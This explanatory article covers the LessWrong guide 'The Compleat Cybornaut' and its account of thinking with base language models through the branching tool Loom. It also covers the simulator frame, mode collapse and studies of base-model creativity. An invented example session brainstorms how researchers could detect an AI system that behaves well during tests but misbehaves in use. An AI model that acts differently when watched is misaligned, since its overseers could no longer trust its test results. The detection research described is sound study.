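# "The Compleat Cybornaut": a guide to thinking with base language models

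## What is "The Compleat Cybornaut", and how does it picture a language model?

*The Compleat Cybornaut* is a guide to thinking and writing with AI language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. ukc10014 published it with Jozdien and NicholasKees (all three are forum names) on 19 May 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum known for discussing AI risk. The guide deals mainly with base models, an earlier stage in the making of a chatbot, which only continue whatever text a person gives them. It argues that someone with practice and suitable tools can do more inventive work with a base model than with a chatbot, while still making every decision about what the work is for.

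The practice is called cyborgism, the proposal that researchers extend their thinking with language models that pursue no goals of their own. The human supplies all the goals and planning, and redirects the model as the text grows.

### Where the guide came from

*Cyborgism* (2023), a post by Janus and Nicholas Kees, credits Connor Leahy of the AI company Conjecture with coining the word "cyborgism". The guide says, slightly inaccurately, that the word comes from the post itself. Janus, a pseudonymous researcher who had spent hundreds of hours experimenting with OpenAI's GPT-3, is the guide's main source but not one of its authors. Most of its theory comes from Janus, as does Loom, the branching text tool that its techniques depend on.

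The guide grew out of AI Safety Camp 2023, a three-and-a-half-month online programme in which volunteers formed research teams. Kees led the team on cyborgism. Remmelt, Linsefors and Uustalu (2023), in *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp edition 8*, trace the guide to an experimental project by Kanad Chakrabarti, who used GPT heavily as a writing aid. This fits the guide, where ukc10014 signs one note as Kanad. GPT-4 wrote most of the cyborgism team's entry in the camp report, so its praise is weak evidence that everyone learned a lot.

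"The Compleat Cybornaut" was intended as an "on-ramp" for readers who knew little about language models or about Janus's theory of them. It describes that theory, as it stood in early 2023, as mostly speculation informed by a lot of hands-on use. The guide is the third of six posts in the *Cyborgism* sequence on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for technical work. It follows the original proposal and a post called *Collective Identity*, and comes directly before two instalments of *Philosophical Cyborg*, in which the same team tried the approach on philosophy.

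### Base models and tuned models

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers make a base model by training a neural network on an enormous body of text, typically a large part of the public internet, to predict each token from the ones before it. Janus gives the example of the sentence "The answer is a question", which yields four exercises. The network has to predict "answer" from "The", then "is" from "The answer", and so on.

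At each step, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure takes the probability $p$ that the network gave to the token that came next and computes a penalty of $-\log p$. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Over billions of steps, the developers adjust the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the total penalty. The penalty doesn't depend on whether a sentence is true or helpful, so a false sentence that people often write is a good prediction.

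To produce text, a program runs the predictor in a loop. It draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and feeds the longer text back in. At each step, the model can take into account only its context, which includes its own earlier output. In May 2023, the context could hold 2,048 tokens for GPT-3, up to 32,000 for GPT-4 and 100,000 for Anthropic's Claude. A different context can change the output drastically, even though the weights stay the same during a session. *The Compleat Cybornaut* counts this effect, called in-context learning, as the last phase of training. That uses the word "training" loosely, but the user does steer the model through its context.

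A base model may not answer a request, because it predicts what text is likely to come next. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI conceded that GPT-3 had learned to predict internet text rather than do what a user asks. Its example was the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 continued with four more requests of the same form, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is a sensible prediction, though useless to the user, because a bare instruction looks like the first line of a worksheet, and the next line is usually another instruction. Questions have the same effect because so many of those on the internet appear in quizzes and lists. To get an explanation from a base model, someone has to write a text in which an explanation is likely to come next, such as a transcript that breaks off just as a teacher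 begins to speak.

The commercial remedy was to train the model further, and the result is a tuned model. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which OpenAI carried out on GPT-3 in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts from real customers, and the developers trained the model to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt, and the developers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which output a contractor would prefer.
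3. The language model generated answers, the reward model scored them, and the developers adjusted the language model's weights to raise the scores.

The tuned version, InstructGPT, did explain the moon landing. OpenAI's raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. InstructGPT stayed well ahead even when the testers added a prefix to GPT-3's prompts to help it follow instructions. Yet the tuning used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training. OpenAI suggested that RLHF mostly "unlocks" abilities that the base model already had but that users struggled to reach by prompting.

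If that is right, the base model could already do nearly everything a chatbot can, along with a great deal that tuning suppresses. "The Compleat Cybornaut" aims to make use of what tuning suppresses. It favors base models for their breadth and criticizes tuning for making a model's answers to a prompt resemble one another, which it calls mode collapse.

### The simulator and its multiverse

The guide takes its picture of a base model from Janus's essay *Simulators*. Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, dates the essay to September 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and relates it to a debate that ran through the 2010s over which design of advanced AI would be safest. Theorists considered an agent that pursues a goal unaided, a genie that carries out an order and then waits for the next, and an oracle that only answers questions. Janus claimed that GPT is none of these.

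The reasons come from how base models behave. Given the opening of a story about a smuggler, a base model will continue with plausible plans for bribes and border crossings. If the scene shifts to the customs office, the smuggler's goals disappear from the text and the model writes the officer's goals just as fluently. It is hard to name any goal that the model itself was pursuing throughout. The model isn't an oracle either, because predicting a foolish character's speech well means writing foolish remarks.

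Janus instead compares a base model to the laws of physics. Physical laws determine what can follow from the state of the world at one moment, much as a base model determines how probable each next token is given the text so far. In this picture, the people, narrators and arguments that appear in the text are like the things that physical laws govern. Janus calls the model a simulator and the things in the text simulacra (singular "simulacrum").

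A wrong answer from a base model is the failure of one simulacrum, set up by one prompt, just as a failed exam is the failure of the student and not of the laws of physics. Another prompt may set up a more capable simulacrum. Trying other prompts was useful advice in 2022, when people kept finding that GPT-3 could do things it had failed at under earlier prompts. But if every failure can be put down to the prompt, the frame doesn't help us work out what a model cannot do at all.

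On this account, goals belong to simulacra, so a simulator can produce a scheming character without scheming itself. Janus argued for this from how base models are trained. During its original training, a base model doesn't generate text. It predicts existing text one token at a time and is scored on those predictions. The training therefore never rewards it for steering a document or a reader in any direction, and Janus saw no reason to expect it to form preferences about such things.

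The second image in the guide is the multiverse. The guide credits it to Janus, and Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, had worked it out in detail two years earlier. Because the program draws each token at random, running the same prompt twice usually gives two different texts. Suppose that after "The door opened and" a model gives the token "the" a probability of 0.3, and that after "the" it gives "cat" a probability of 0.1 (these numbers are invented). The continuation "the cat" then has a probability of 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, and someone who ran the prompt a hundred times would meet it about three times. The probability of a whole text is the same kind of product carried on to its last token:

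$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The possible continuations therefore form a tree that forks at each token, and each run of the model follows one path through it. Reynolds and McDonell compared this tree to Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a measurement happens, each in its own branch of reality.

They also separated two reasons why branches differ. The first is that future events may be open, so the hero escapes in some branches and not in others. The second is that the text may leave the present unsettled. If a story has not revealed whether a mentor is good or evil, some continuations will contain a good mentor and others an evil one, and no hidden fact decides between them. The second reason surprises newcomers more, because they tend to assume that the mentor's character is already fixed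 in the model.

The quantum part of the comparison is unnecessary, since the tree follows from ordinary probability. The analogy also fails where it matters most to a user. In Everett's picture, every branch is real and no observer can visit the others, whereas a language model's branch exists only once somebody generates it. That person can then read several branches side by side and pick one, which is what Loom is for. "The Compleat Cybornaut" calls the multiverse an "intuition pump", and it seems right to treat it as no more than that.

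*The Compleat Cybornaut* gives less space to a third image, "semiotic physics", which treats text as a small universe with its own dynamics. It describes our universe as having a vast number of possible states and fairly simple laws, and a language model as having comparatively few states (the possible contexts) and an extremely complicated law, which includes grammar, meaning, genre and much else. Still, with a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens and 2,048 places to fill, GPT-3 has so many possible full contexts that the number is more than 9,600 digits long. The hope was to borrow mathematics from the study of dynamical systems, such as chaos (a tiny change in the prompt leads to completely different text) and attractors (many different starting points settle into the same pattern). According to a footnote, the link between this mathematics and talk of characters is informal and rests on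 watching what models do, so in 2023 semiotic physics had a vocabulary but not yet a theory.

### Do the pictures make claims?

Readers of *Simulators* had already objected that "predictor" is a better description of a language model because it assumes less. "The Compleat Cybornaut" responds that the "sole utility" of such frames "is in being evocative", and that they aren't rival claims about what the models are. It argues that neural networks are too complicated to describe exactly, so people should use whichever picture most easily brings good predictions to mind, and that this choice will vary with taste.

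The disclaimer is right about the arithmetic, since all parties agree that the model maps a context to a list of probabilities. But a picture that people value for its predictions has factual content, because those predictions can be wrong. "The Compleat Cybornaut" comes close to granting this. It says that someone who reasoned only from the network's mechanics would be unlikely to foresee how models change with size or with RLHF as readily as someone with a higher-level picture, which is a testable claim about the world.

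*Simulators* also makes factual claims, which can be checked and corrected in a way that a mere picture can't, and at least one of them was wrong. Janus argued that a predictor can outdo the people or programs whose behaviour it learned from, and cited Decision Transformer as proof. This system supposedly matched the best methods for learning from recorded behaviour, even though its recordings showed only random actions. Researchers who had run that experiment replied that with random recordings the system reached just 4% of the performance it reached with expert ones. The general argument may still hold without its best example.

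The case for "predictor" also concerns the limits of a model's abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field of AI alignment, argued in April 2023 that GPTs are predictors, not imitators. He supposed that the internet contains a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the two primes. The person who made the list only had to multiply, but a model that predicts each line from left to right has to factor the product, which is far harder. Predicting a text can therefore take more ability than writing it did, and anyone who pictures the model as playing the part of human authors may wrongly assume that its abilities stop at the human level.

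This is a good argument against a careless reading of "simulator". It is weaker against Janus, who had already written in *Simulators* that something able to predict everyone would be more formidable than any of the people it predicts. How the network arrives at its probabilities remains in dispute. In the simulator frame, the simulation is the loop of predicting, drawing a token and predicting again. The text is the simulation's state, and the network supplies the rule for getting from one state to the next, by whatever means. The word "simulation" can suggest that the network finds the next word by running a miniature world forward inside itself, but the frame does not require this.

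A comment under *The Compleat Cybornaut* makes much the same point. The commenter is probably Janus, since the comment mentions "my" unpublished posts in the series that *Simulators* began. The commenter objects that the guide treats predictor, simulator and constraint solver as competitors, when understanding any one of them thoroughly leads to the others. "Predictor" describes a single step. "Constraint solver" describes what that step has to achieve, which is to find a next token that fits all the clues in the context at once, from the plot to the author's spelling. "Simulator" describes what happens when the steps are chained together. The comment doesn't fully support its claims, because the longer argument was in the unpublished posts, but it seems correct on this point.

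The three descriptions are compatible, but they are not equally safe to reason from. The inference "It is only a simulator, so it has no goals" depends on Janus's argument about training, though it sounds as if it follows from the word "simulator" alone. It holds only for models with that kind of training.

### Tuned models as characters

Part of the theory of base models in *Simulators* has become close to a developer's official account, even though ChatGPT arrived within months of it and nearly everyone has since used tuned models. In *The Persona Selection Model*, published on Anthropic's alignment blog, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model learns to simulate many different characters in its first training, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. They draw on evidence from models' behaviour, from how the effects of training on one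 thing spread to others, and from study of the networks' internals.

In Anthropic's plain-language version, which closely resembles Janus's account, the user is talking "not to the AI itself but to a character" in a story that the AI generates. Anthropic also explains how a base model can pass for a chatbot before any tuning. The developers lay the text out as a dialogue between a user and an Assistant, and the model continues it with what such an Assistant would probably say. This again solves the worksheet problem by giving the model a document in which the answer is likely to come next.

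The distinction between simulator and simulacrum has held up well, and it still guards against treating the Assistant's personality as a full description of the network. In its research on the "assistant axis", Anthropic writes that even the people who shape the Assistant do not fully know who it is, because its personality rests on countless associations in the training text. We would expect this if developers choose one of the many characters a model can play and then train it further. However, the persona model is a proposal from a company that makes such assistants, and it leaves open how much of a model's behaviour it covers.

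Other parts of the frame fit tuned models less well. With a base model, the context decides which character appears, and any character is as available as any other. Tuning makes one character the default, so the user has much less control over which one appears. The argument about goals is also weaker, because it relied on a base model never generating text in training and so never being rewarded for the effects of what it writes. In the third step of RLHF, the model writes whole answers and the training favours those that score well. Kees and Janus themselves warned in *Cyborgism* that tuning gradually makes models more goal-directed. Marks and colleagues list as an important open question whether a tuned model might have sources of agency outside the Assistant character, and whether that might change in future models. A reader of the guide can rely on the simulator picture when working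 with a base model, but it does not settle whether a tuned model has aims of its own.

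## How do you think with a base model in Loom?

Someone working with a base model writes the start of a document, has the model continue it several times, and picks the continuation that seems most worth pursuing. They spend little time asking the model questions. Loom sends the text so far to a model, gets back several completions and stores each one as a new branch of a tree. The user can compare the branches, continue any of them and come back to the others later.

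### Where Loom came from

Janus started in the summer of 2020 with AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that was then the only public way to use GPT-3. Janus recounts in *Cyborgism* that the retry button was essential, because GPT-3's first completion was usually far worse than what it could produce on a luckier try. But each retry took about 15 seconds, and the game didn't support branching. Janus saved the alternatives in linked Google Docs, then moved them to a diagram app, and finally wrote a web app that ran many copies of the game at once and showed up to a dozen completions together.

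The name came from GPT-3's output. In one of Janus's stories, a character broke off a fight to describe a "Loom of Time", and a later branch contained an operating manual for it. Janus then got direct access to GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, which lets other programs call the model, and built a working Loom. According to *The Compleat Cybornaut*, Janus first built Loom for Latitude, the company behind AI Dungeon, but Janus's first-hand account is probably more reliable.

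Conjecture owns a successor to Loom called Bonsai, but there are also open versions. socketteer's *loom* is the original Python program and is unstable, according to its documentation. The documentation includes instructions for running Llama 3, so somebody has updated it since Meta released that model in April 2024. The *Loom plugin for Obsidian* rebuilds the tool inside a note-taking program. system3.md's *Loom* page dates the plugin's release to 3 May 2023, and Obsidian Stats figures from about September 2025 put its latest update in about March 2025. deepfates's *textile* runs in a browser and looks like a Game Boy. There is no firm evidence that anyone is maintaining any of the three in 2026, so a newcomer should check the date of the last change before choosing one.

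A suitable model is harder to find than a suitable loom. Textile connects to a service that offers Claude, Gemini and many other models, most of them tuned. *Getting Started with Base Models*, a community page, says that code-davinci-002, the base model the guide's team used, has been withdrawn, and that GPT-4's base version is open only to private researchers. The page directs readers to a hosted base version of Llama 3.1, but warns that the Llama models are "annealed". This usually means that the developers ended the original training with selected, high-quality text, which can leave a nominal base model behaving partly like an assistant. One test is to prompt the model for a random number many times and see whether the same few numbers keep coming up.

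### One question from start to finish

In this invented session, a researcher wants ideas about how a team could tell whether an AI system behaves well only during tests. A base model may well answer a bare question with more questions, so the guide recommends demonstrating the desired behaviour, for example by quoting a historical figure who says something like the answer the user wants.

The researcher therefore writes a page of a seminar transcript. In it, an auditor has just described a system that passed every test and then misbehaved in use. An engineer who has run hundreds of such tests begins to reply, and the page breaks off at "The first thing I'd change is". The earlier part of the transcript matters as much as this last line, because the engineer's next answer will probably be about as precise or as vague as the previous ones.

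"The Compleat Cybornaut" reports that dialogues work particularly well, though this is one user's experience rather than a measurement. Janus has also used stories, comment threads, instruction manuals and collections of quotations. The kind of ideas the user wants would naturally turn up in all of these.

The researcher may also have a model write or polish the opening page. According to the guide, people generally write worse than language models, at least in style, and unknowingly reveal information about themselves through word choice and rhythm. A base model uses all such clues, so if the opening reads like a hurried note, the engineer's answer may too. But a page written by a chatbot also contains clues to its origin, and a base model that picks up the chatbot's manner will continue in it. A page from a real seminar would avoid both problems, if the researcher can find one that fits.

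Next, the researcher generates eight completions. Three turn into stories about the engineer's career, and two suggest making tests look more like ordinary use. One cites a government standard that doesn't exist, and one repeats the auditor's point. The last proposes planting fake signs of a test during ordinary use, to see whether the system's behaviour improves. The researcher hadn't thought of that and continues from that completion.

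From this point, the guide allows the researcher to steer only by choosing among completions or to add text as well. Janus writes very little by hand and steers mostly by selection, partly because the model often writes in a style that Janus would find hard to match. Janus's additions are small, often half a sentence or a single word. In the seminar, the researcher might start the auditor's next line with "The trouble with that is", which makes an objection very likely and leaves its content to the model.

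Loom also lets the user edit earlier text and regenerate everything after it. The researcher could replace the engineer with a psychologist who studies how people act when they know someone is watching, and see what the same question leads to. The original branch stays in the tree, so if the seminar is stuck arguing about budgets six rounds later, the researcher can go back to the first fork and pursue one of the suggestions about making tests look ordinary.

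Once a few branches look promising, "The Compleat Cybornaut" suggests moving them to a tuned model, which is better at logic and at recalling facts. The researcher might ask a chatbot to turn the idea of fake signs into an experiment and list the ways it could mislead. The workflow the guide describes, from April 2023, used code-davinci-002 for exploring and ChatGPT-4 for refining. The guide acknowledges that the comparison was uneven, because the second model was also newer and more capable. This experience supports using a stronger model for the second stage, but it can't show how much of the benefit came from tuning.

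The researcher needs to know the subject well enough to write a transcript that an expert could plausibly have spoken in, notice that the government standard is fictitious, and see which proposal is new. Someone who knows little about testing AI systems would tend to pick whichever completion sounded most confident, and Loom would then produce more text like it. In the guide's phrase, GPTs "augment sapience, they don't cure ignorance". "The Compleat Cybornaut" treats this need for expertise as closer to a feature than a bug, on the grounds that planning should stay with the human. It also describes the hope of building a library of prompts for particular fields, so that people who know a field wouldn't need hours to get useful work out of the model.

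### Which work can survive the drift

The guide notes that a base model does not explicitly distinguish its own earlier output from what the user wrote. Small oddities in one paragraph make further oddities more likely in the next. Over a long session, the text drifts from the prompt in tone and content, which the guide describes as an accumulation of error or, more kindly, of "weirdness".

Whether this matters depends on what is being written. Fiction tolerates variance, because a surprise can just make it a slightly different story. Variance is more harmful in a scientific paper, because once a false claim gets in, the model is continuing a bad paper and is likely to continue it badly. Bad style is still a problem in fiction, since a clumsy passage is evidence of a clumsy author and makes more clumsy writing likely. The models of 2023 were bad at poetry and mostly produced unimaginative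 rhymes.

The guide places moral philosophy somewhere in the middle, because a range of possible answers can be useful there, and technical alignment research probably on the hostile side. It then divides research into stages, some of which tolerate more variation than others, and this is more useful than sorting whole fields. The engineer's fictitious standard doesn't ruin the seminar, because people in seminars get things wrong and the auditor can object in the next line. A written test procedure that relied on the same standard would be useless. The guide is less convincing when it places literature review roughly within the abilities of 2023 models, since it also warns that they invent facts, and a literature review can't include invented references.

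### Temperature, length and number

The setting that users change most is temperature, which controls how strongly the random draw favours likely tokens. If the model gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$, then at temperature $T$ the program draws it with probability

$$q_i=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T=1$ the probabilities don't change. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5 these become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the most likely token is chosen more often. At 1.5 they become about 0.52, 0.33 and 0.16, which gives the least likely token a better chance.

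*The Compleat Cybornaut* recommends temperatures from 0.5 to just above 1.0 for base models. Lower settings tend to produce repetition, and users report gibberish above 1.5. The example with three tokens understates the risk at 1.5, because a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, nearly all of them absurd at any given point. Imagine ten sensible tokens that share 99% of the probability equally and 10,000 absurd ones that share the remaining 1%. At a temperature of 1.2 the absurd tokens together get about 6%, and at 1.5 they get about 32%. Each absurd token the model produced would also become part of the context for the next.

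The guide suggests a temperature of 1.2 to 1.3 for ChatGPT-4. Lower temperatures gave nearly the same text every time because of mode collapse, while higher ones produced word salad. Raising the temperature can spread out a tuned model's likely choices, but it does so by making every unlikely token more probable, whether inventive or absurd.

Completion length is mostly a matter of taste. Long completions take longer to read and can garble the layout of a dialogue, but they give a story room to develop. deepfates offers four lengths in textile, from single words (at most 12 tokens) to a page (900). Janus usually forks again within a paragraph.

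"The Compleat Cybornaut" reports using 5 to 10 completions near the start of a tree and fewer than three a few levels down. The larger number gives variety while the direction is still open, and the smaller number speeds up the process and keeps the text on its subject. If a promising branch gets stuck in dull text, the user can raise the temperature or the number of completions again. Janus also chooses deliberately where to fork the text. socketteer's program helps with this by plotting the possible next tokens as blocks and providing keys for stepping through the alternatives to a token already in the text.

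### What pruning does

Janus describes the core of the method as "manual iterative rejection sampling". Rejection sampling means drawing candidates at random and discarding those that fail a test. In Loom, the user decides which candidates to discard, and does so again at every fork.

If a tenth of completions are good, eight tries have a $1-0.9^8$, or about 57%, chance of yielding at least one good completion. Two tries have only a 19% chance. The guide's practice of generating fewer than three completions deeper in the tree therefore makes sense only if good completions have become more common by then. This can happen because the context now consists of text the user has already approved. If half the completions are good, two tries yield at least one good completion 75% of the time.

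Janus keeps generating completions until one is good enough, rather than fixing the number in advance. The average is under five, though a difficult fork can take about 100. If only one completion in a hundred has what the user wants, the user has an 8% chance of finding it in eight tries and a 63% chance in 100. Generating until a completion is good enough is also closer to true rejection sampling than picking the best of eight, which forces the user to accept one even when all eight are poor.

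We can also measure the user's steering in bits. Choosing one of $N$ completions supplies at most $\log_2 N$ bits, and supplies that many only if the user was equally likely to choose each one. Suppose a session has two forks with eight completions each, followed by six forks with two each. The user reads 28 completions and supplies at most $2\times3+6\times1=12$ bits, enough to single out one possibility in 4,096. Choosing once among 28 complete texts would supply less than 5 bits, so frequent forks give much more control than retrying the whole text. Fourteen forks with two completions each would allow up to 14 bits from the same number of completions. Eight completions at each of the first forks can still make sense, because good ideas may be rare and everything later depends on the first choices.

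Typing a token can narrow the possibilities far more than making one selection. If the model gave the typed token a probability of one in 4,096, that token narrows them as much as all eight choices together. This helps explain how Janus can steer with single words. The advantage of selection is that the text remains something the model was likely to write, so the style stays consistent.

The guide describes pruning as "conditioning or re-mapping the probabilities" from which the model generates. "Conditioning" is right, but "re-mapping" is loose, because pruning changes the context, not the model's probabilities for any given context. By changing the context, pruning can greatly change which finished texts the person and the model are likely to produce together. When Janus first began choosing among a dozen completions at a time, the writing improved so much that Janus was at times almost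 convinced that AI Dungeon had changed the model or that the model was learning from the sessions, though neither was true.

The user judges each completion before seeing what follows from it, so a run of sensible choices may still end somewhere unhelpful, such as the argument about budgets. Unlike an ordinary retry button, Loom keeps the rejected branches, so the user can go back to one.

### What it costs

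Most apps show only one branch. *Choose-Your-Own-Adventure AI Dungeon Games*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, points out that showing players every option means generating many samples and discarding most of them. In the session with 28 completions, the user keeps eight. If each completion is 100 tokens long, the user pays for 2,800 tokens of output and keeps 800.

The input can cost more than the output, because the model retains nothing between calls and the program has to send the whole text again each time. Suppose the prompt is 1,000 tokens long and the user wants 1,000 more. Generating them in a single call sends 1,000 tokens of input. Generating them in ten calls, 100 tokens at a time, sends 1,000, then 1,100, and so on up to 1,900, for a total of 14,500. For this reason, "The Compleat Cybornaut" warned in 2023 that many short completions in series cost much more than a few long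 ones, and that high prices would lead users to generate fewer and longer completions.

Forks cost more if the program has to request each completion separately, because every call sends the prompt again. The session with 28 completions would send 10,800 input tokens with one call per fork, but 34,200 with one call per completion. Not every server can return several completions at once. *Getting Started with Base Models* notes that the simple server it recommends for running a model at home returns only one, and suggests another program for larger batches.

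Prompt caching has since made the guide's warning less serious. The provider stores the model's intermediate calculations for a text, then reuses them when the next call begins with the same text and charges less for that part. If reused tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the ten calls above would cost about as much as 3,160 ordinary input tokens instead of 14,500. Caching works well with Loom because sibling branches share everything up to their fork. An edit near the top of the document loses most of the benefit, since everything after it must be recalculated. Stored calculations also expire if the user stays away too long, and the saving depends on whether the base model's host offers caching.

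Caching doesn't reduce the time spent reading. Getting one paragraph from a hundred completions of 100 tokens each means reading roughly 7,500 words. Janus's largest tree had about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch was about 300 pages, only 3% of the total. GPT-3's context could hold only about three of those pages at a time. Loom lets the user attach a hidden "memory" to a point in the tree to put chosen facts back into the context, but the user still has to remember what happened 200 pages earlier and decide that it matters.

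## Does the method work, and are base models really more inventive?

*Philosophical Cyborg (Part 1)*, published in June 2023, describes how the guide's lead author, ukc10014, used the method to respond to a 2018 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano asked whether an AI that doesn't share human goals might still be a good successor to humanity. He separated having good preferences from being able to suffer, and warned that sympathy for an AI is not enough reason to hand it control. He also imagined simulating an Earth-like world until intelligent life evolved there, then handing over the real world if the simulated civilisation turned out to be good.

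### The trial

ukc10014 followed the guide's workflow, with code-davinci-002 for exploring and ChatGPT-4 for refining. The trees were wide and shallow, because the text in deep ones tended to drift into rants or repetition.

One prompt had the base model speak as Christiano. The model produced short, clear arguments, but some read like parody, and ukc10014 didn't check them carefully against Christiano's real views. To get away from the essay's voice, ukc10014 then set up a panel of thinkers discussing the "point of view of the universe". The panel included the philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit, as well as Donna Haraway and Édouard Glissant, who came from outside the usual debates about AI.

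When asked for more sources, the model suggested some sensible ones, such as the moral philosopher Christine Korsgaard. But it also cited a "Genersurzenko, V.", who was apparently made up, and a work by the real AI researcher Frank Rosenblatt that ukc10014 couldn't find. The ideas credited to these sources still seemed reasonable. A false attribution does little harm in brainstorming if someone removes it before publication.

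ChatGPT-4 broke the essay down into as many as 100 questions, then into sub-questions. Many were useful, but none was especially surprising after what the base model had produced. This is only limited evidence that the base model is more inventive, because whichever model came second would have had less left to add. ChatGPT-4 was better than expected at explaining obscure points in the essay. It also gave passable summaries of two of Parfit's books, though ukc10014 didn't know the books well enough to judge the summaries properly.

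Drafting the reply was harder. ChatGPT-4 rarely produced interesting comments on a whole draft, so ukc10014 had to choose a passage and ask how a particular source related to it. Its answers tended to support whatever a leading question implied, and useful criticism was hard to get. It was also little help in planning the argument, though the guide recommends leaving planning to the human anyway. ukc10014 also had to read pages of output to catch made-up claims and contradictions. The post leaves open whether the models "reduce researcher workload or increase confusion, or both".

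ukc10014 says that the trial was neither rigorous nor quantified. It had one user and one essay, and no second reply written without the base model. A fair test would give similar researchers the same question and the same number of hours, some with Loom and a base model and others with a chatbot. Judges would then rate the replies without knowing how each was written.

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment by Padmakumar and He, which found that essays people wrote with a base model's help differed more from one another than essays written with an RLHF-tuned model's help. That supports the guide on variety, but it doesn't show whether the essays were better or whether branching would have helped.

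### What the other users gained

The rest of the camp team mostly built tools. AI Safety Camp's summary lists six projects, including a simulated Alignment Forum that shows what comments a post might attract and a note-taking plugin that asks its user questions. The summary reports no measurement of whether anyone's research improved.

Janus, who had far more practice than the team, gave a mixed verdict. In *Cyborgism*, Janus wrote that GPT-3 had not been "massively directly helpful" for alignment research, because the model was too weak and the research too difficult. Yet there was a running joke that whenever a collaborator had an idea, it had already appeared in GPT's output for Janus days or months earlier. So the model could produce ideas that researchers took seriously. But Janus generated thousands of pages, and nobody counted how many bad ideas they contained.

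For Janus, the main benefit was learning how the models behave. In 2020, Janus wrote about chain-of-thought prompting (getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers), about two years before the technique became widely known. Janus also credits this experience with most of the ideas in *Simulators* and with noticing the details of mode collapse. Janus's account of mode collapse was right about one model's behaviour but wrong about how OpenAI had trained that model.

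### Mode collapse and its disputed cause

*The Compleat Cybornaut* says that mode collapse involves both lost variety and strong attractors, which pull the text back to the same place even after the user has changed it. Attractors are a particular problem in Loom, because editing and choosing achieve little if every branch leads to the same ending. The guide says that base models have attractors too, but that small changes are more likely to send their text somewhere new.

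Janus's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) gives examples from text-davinci-002, a tuned model in the GPT-3 family. When Janus asked it "are bugs real?", it kept replying that there was no one answer, and it often gave its chosen tokens probabilities above 99%. Janus then changed the second sentence of a reply to say that some people naively mistake shadows for substance, and let the model continue. The reply still ended with the same sentence as before. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text soon became incoherent.

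Janus blamed RLHF, but later learned from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002, and added a correction to the post. OpenAI had instead trained the model to imitate highly rated answers. "The Compleat Cybornaut" came out after the correction, but it still uses text-davinci-002 as its example in a passage about RLHF. It also compares text-davinci-002 with davinci, although the model's base was code-davinci-002.

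*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), a reply from Conjecture, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. On one of Janus's prompts for a random number between 0 and 100, text-davinci-002 had strongly favoured 97, but text-davinci-003 did not. Across four prompts, the base model's choices were not consistently more spread out than the tuned models'. The reply suggested that imitation training might cause more collapse than RLHF.

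Gwern Branwen objected in the comments that the spread of next-token probabilities can miss a loss of variety. He cited an example from Christiano in which a model trained with reinforcement learning ended every story at a wedding party. Because the stories could reach the party by many routes, the probabilities at any one step might look normal. This is a good objection, so a proper test has to compare whole answers by their meaning. It should also compare each tuned model with its base model.

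### Random numbers, games and poems

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions. They asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers from each. The base model's answers were fairly evenly spread, with a slight preference for 7. All four tuned versions favoured 7 much more, and Meta's own tuned version chose it most of the time. The version trained only by imitation was the least distorted of the four, which counts against Conjecture's suggestion, at least for this family of models.

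The models also played rock-paper-scissors against a program that used their probabilities to choose the best counter-move. The larger base model won 34% of rounds and lost 49%. Meta's tuned version won 17% and lost 67%, because it was easier to predict.

The poetry contests are more relevant to the guide. For each of four topics, people compared five short poems from the base model with five from each of two tuned models. The base model wrote the poem judged most original in all four contests, but the most preferred poem in only one and the most pleasant in none. Its example poem about coffee describes caffeine acting on the brain, while the tuned models' examples both describe the aroma.

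This way of judging suits Loom, where the user keeps the best completion and can ignore the rest. The base model also received only a bare instruction, which is a poor way to prompt this kind of model. Still, 20 poems per model is a small sample, and most of the base model's poems were unpopular. Its median rank for preference was 10.5 out of 15.

### How much of the variety is usable?

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, measured both variety and quality. For each prompt, they took ten answers each from the base and tuned versions of a small Llama 3 model and grouped the answers that meant the same thing. The base version gave about 8.1 distinct answers, and the tuned version about 2.6. But a separate scoring model rated the base version's quality at 1.28 and the tuned version's at 7.62.

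Scoring models of this kind learn from human preferences. In West and Potts's contests, those preferences correlated with pleasantness but not with originality, so the score may penalise some answers for being unusual. That probably doesn't explain so large a gap, and much of what the base model wrote was probably bad.

Shypula and colleagues therefore counted only the distinct outputs that were good enough to use. If a model produces $K$ outputs for a prompt, its score in the simplest version of their measure is

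$$D=\frac{\text{number of different outputs that pass a quality test}}{K}$$

They applied this idea to 108 open-ended programming tasks, because a computer can check the results. A program passed if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input. Two programs counted as different if they returned different results for at least one of those inputs.

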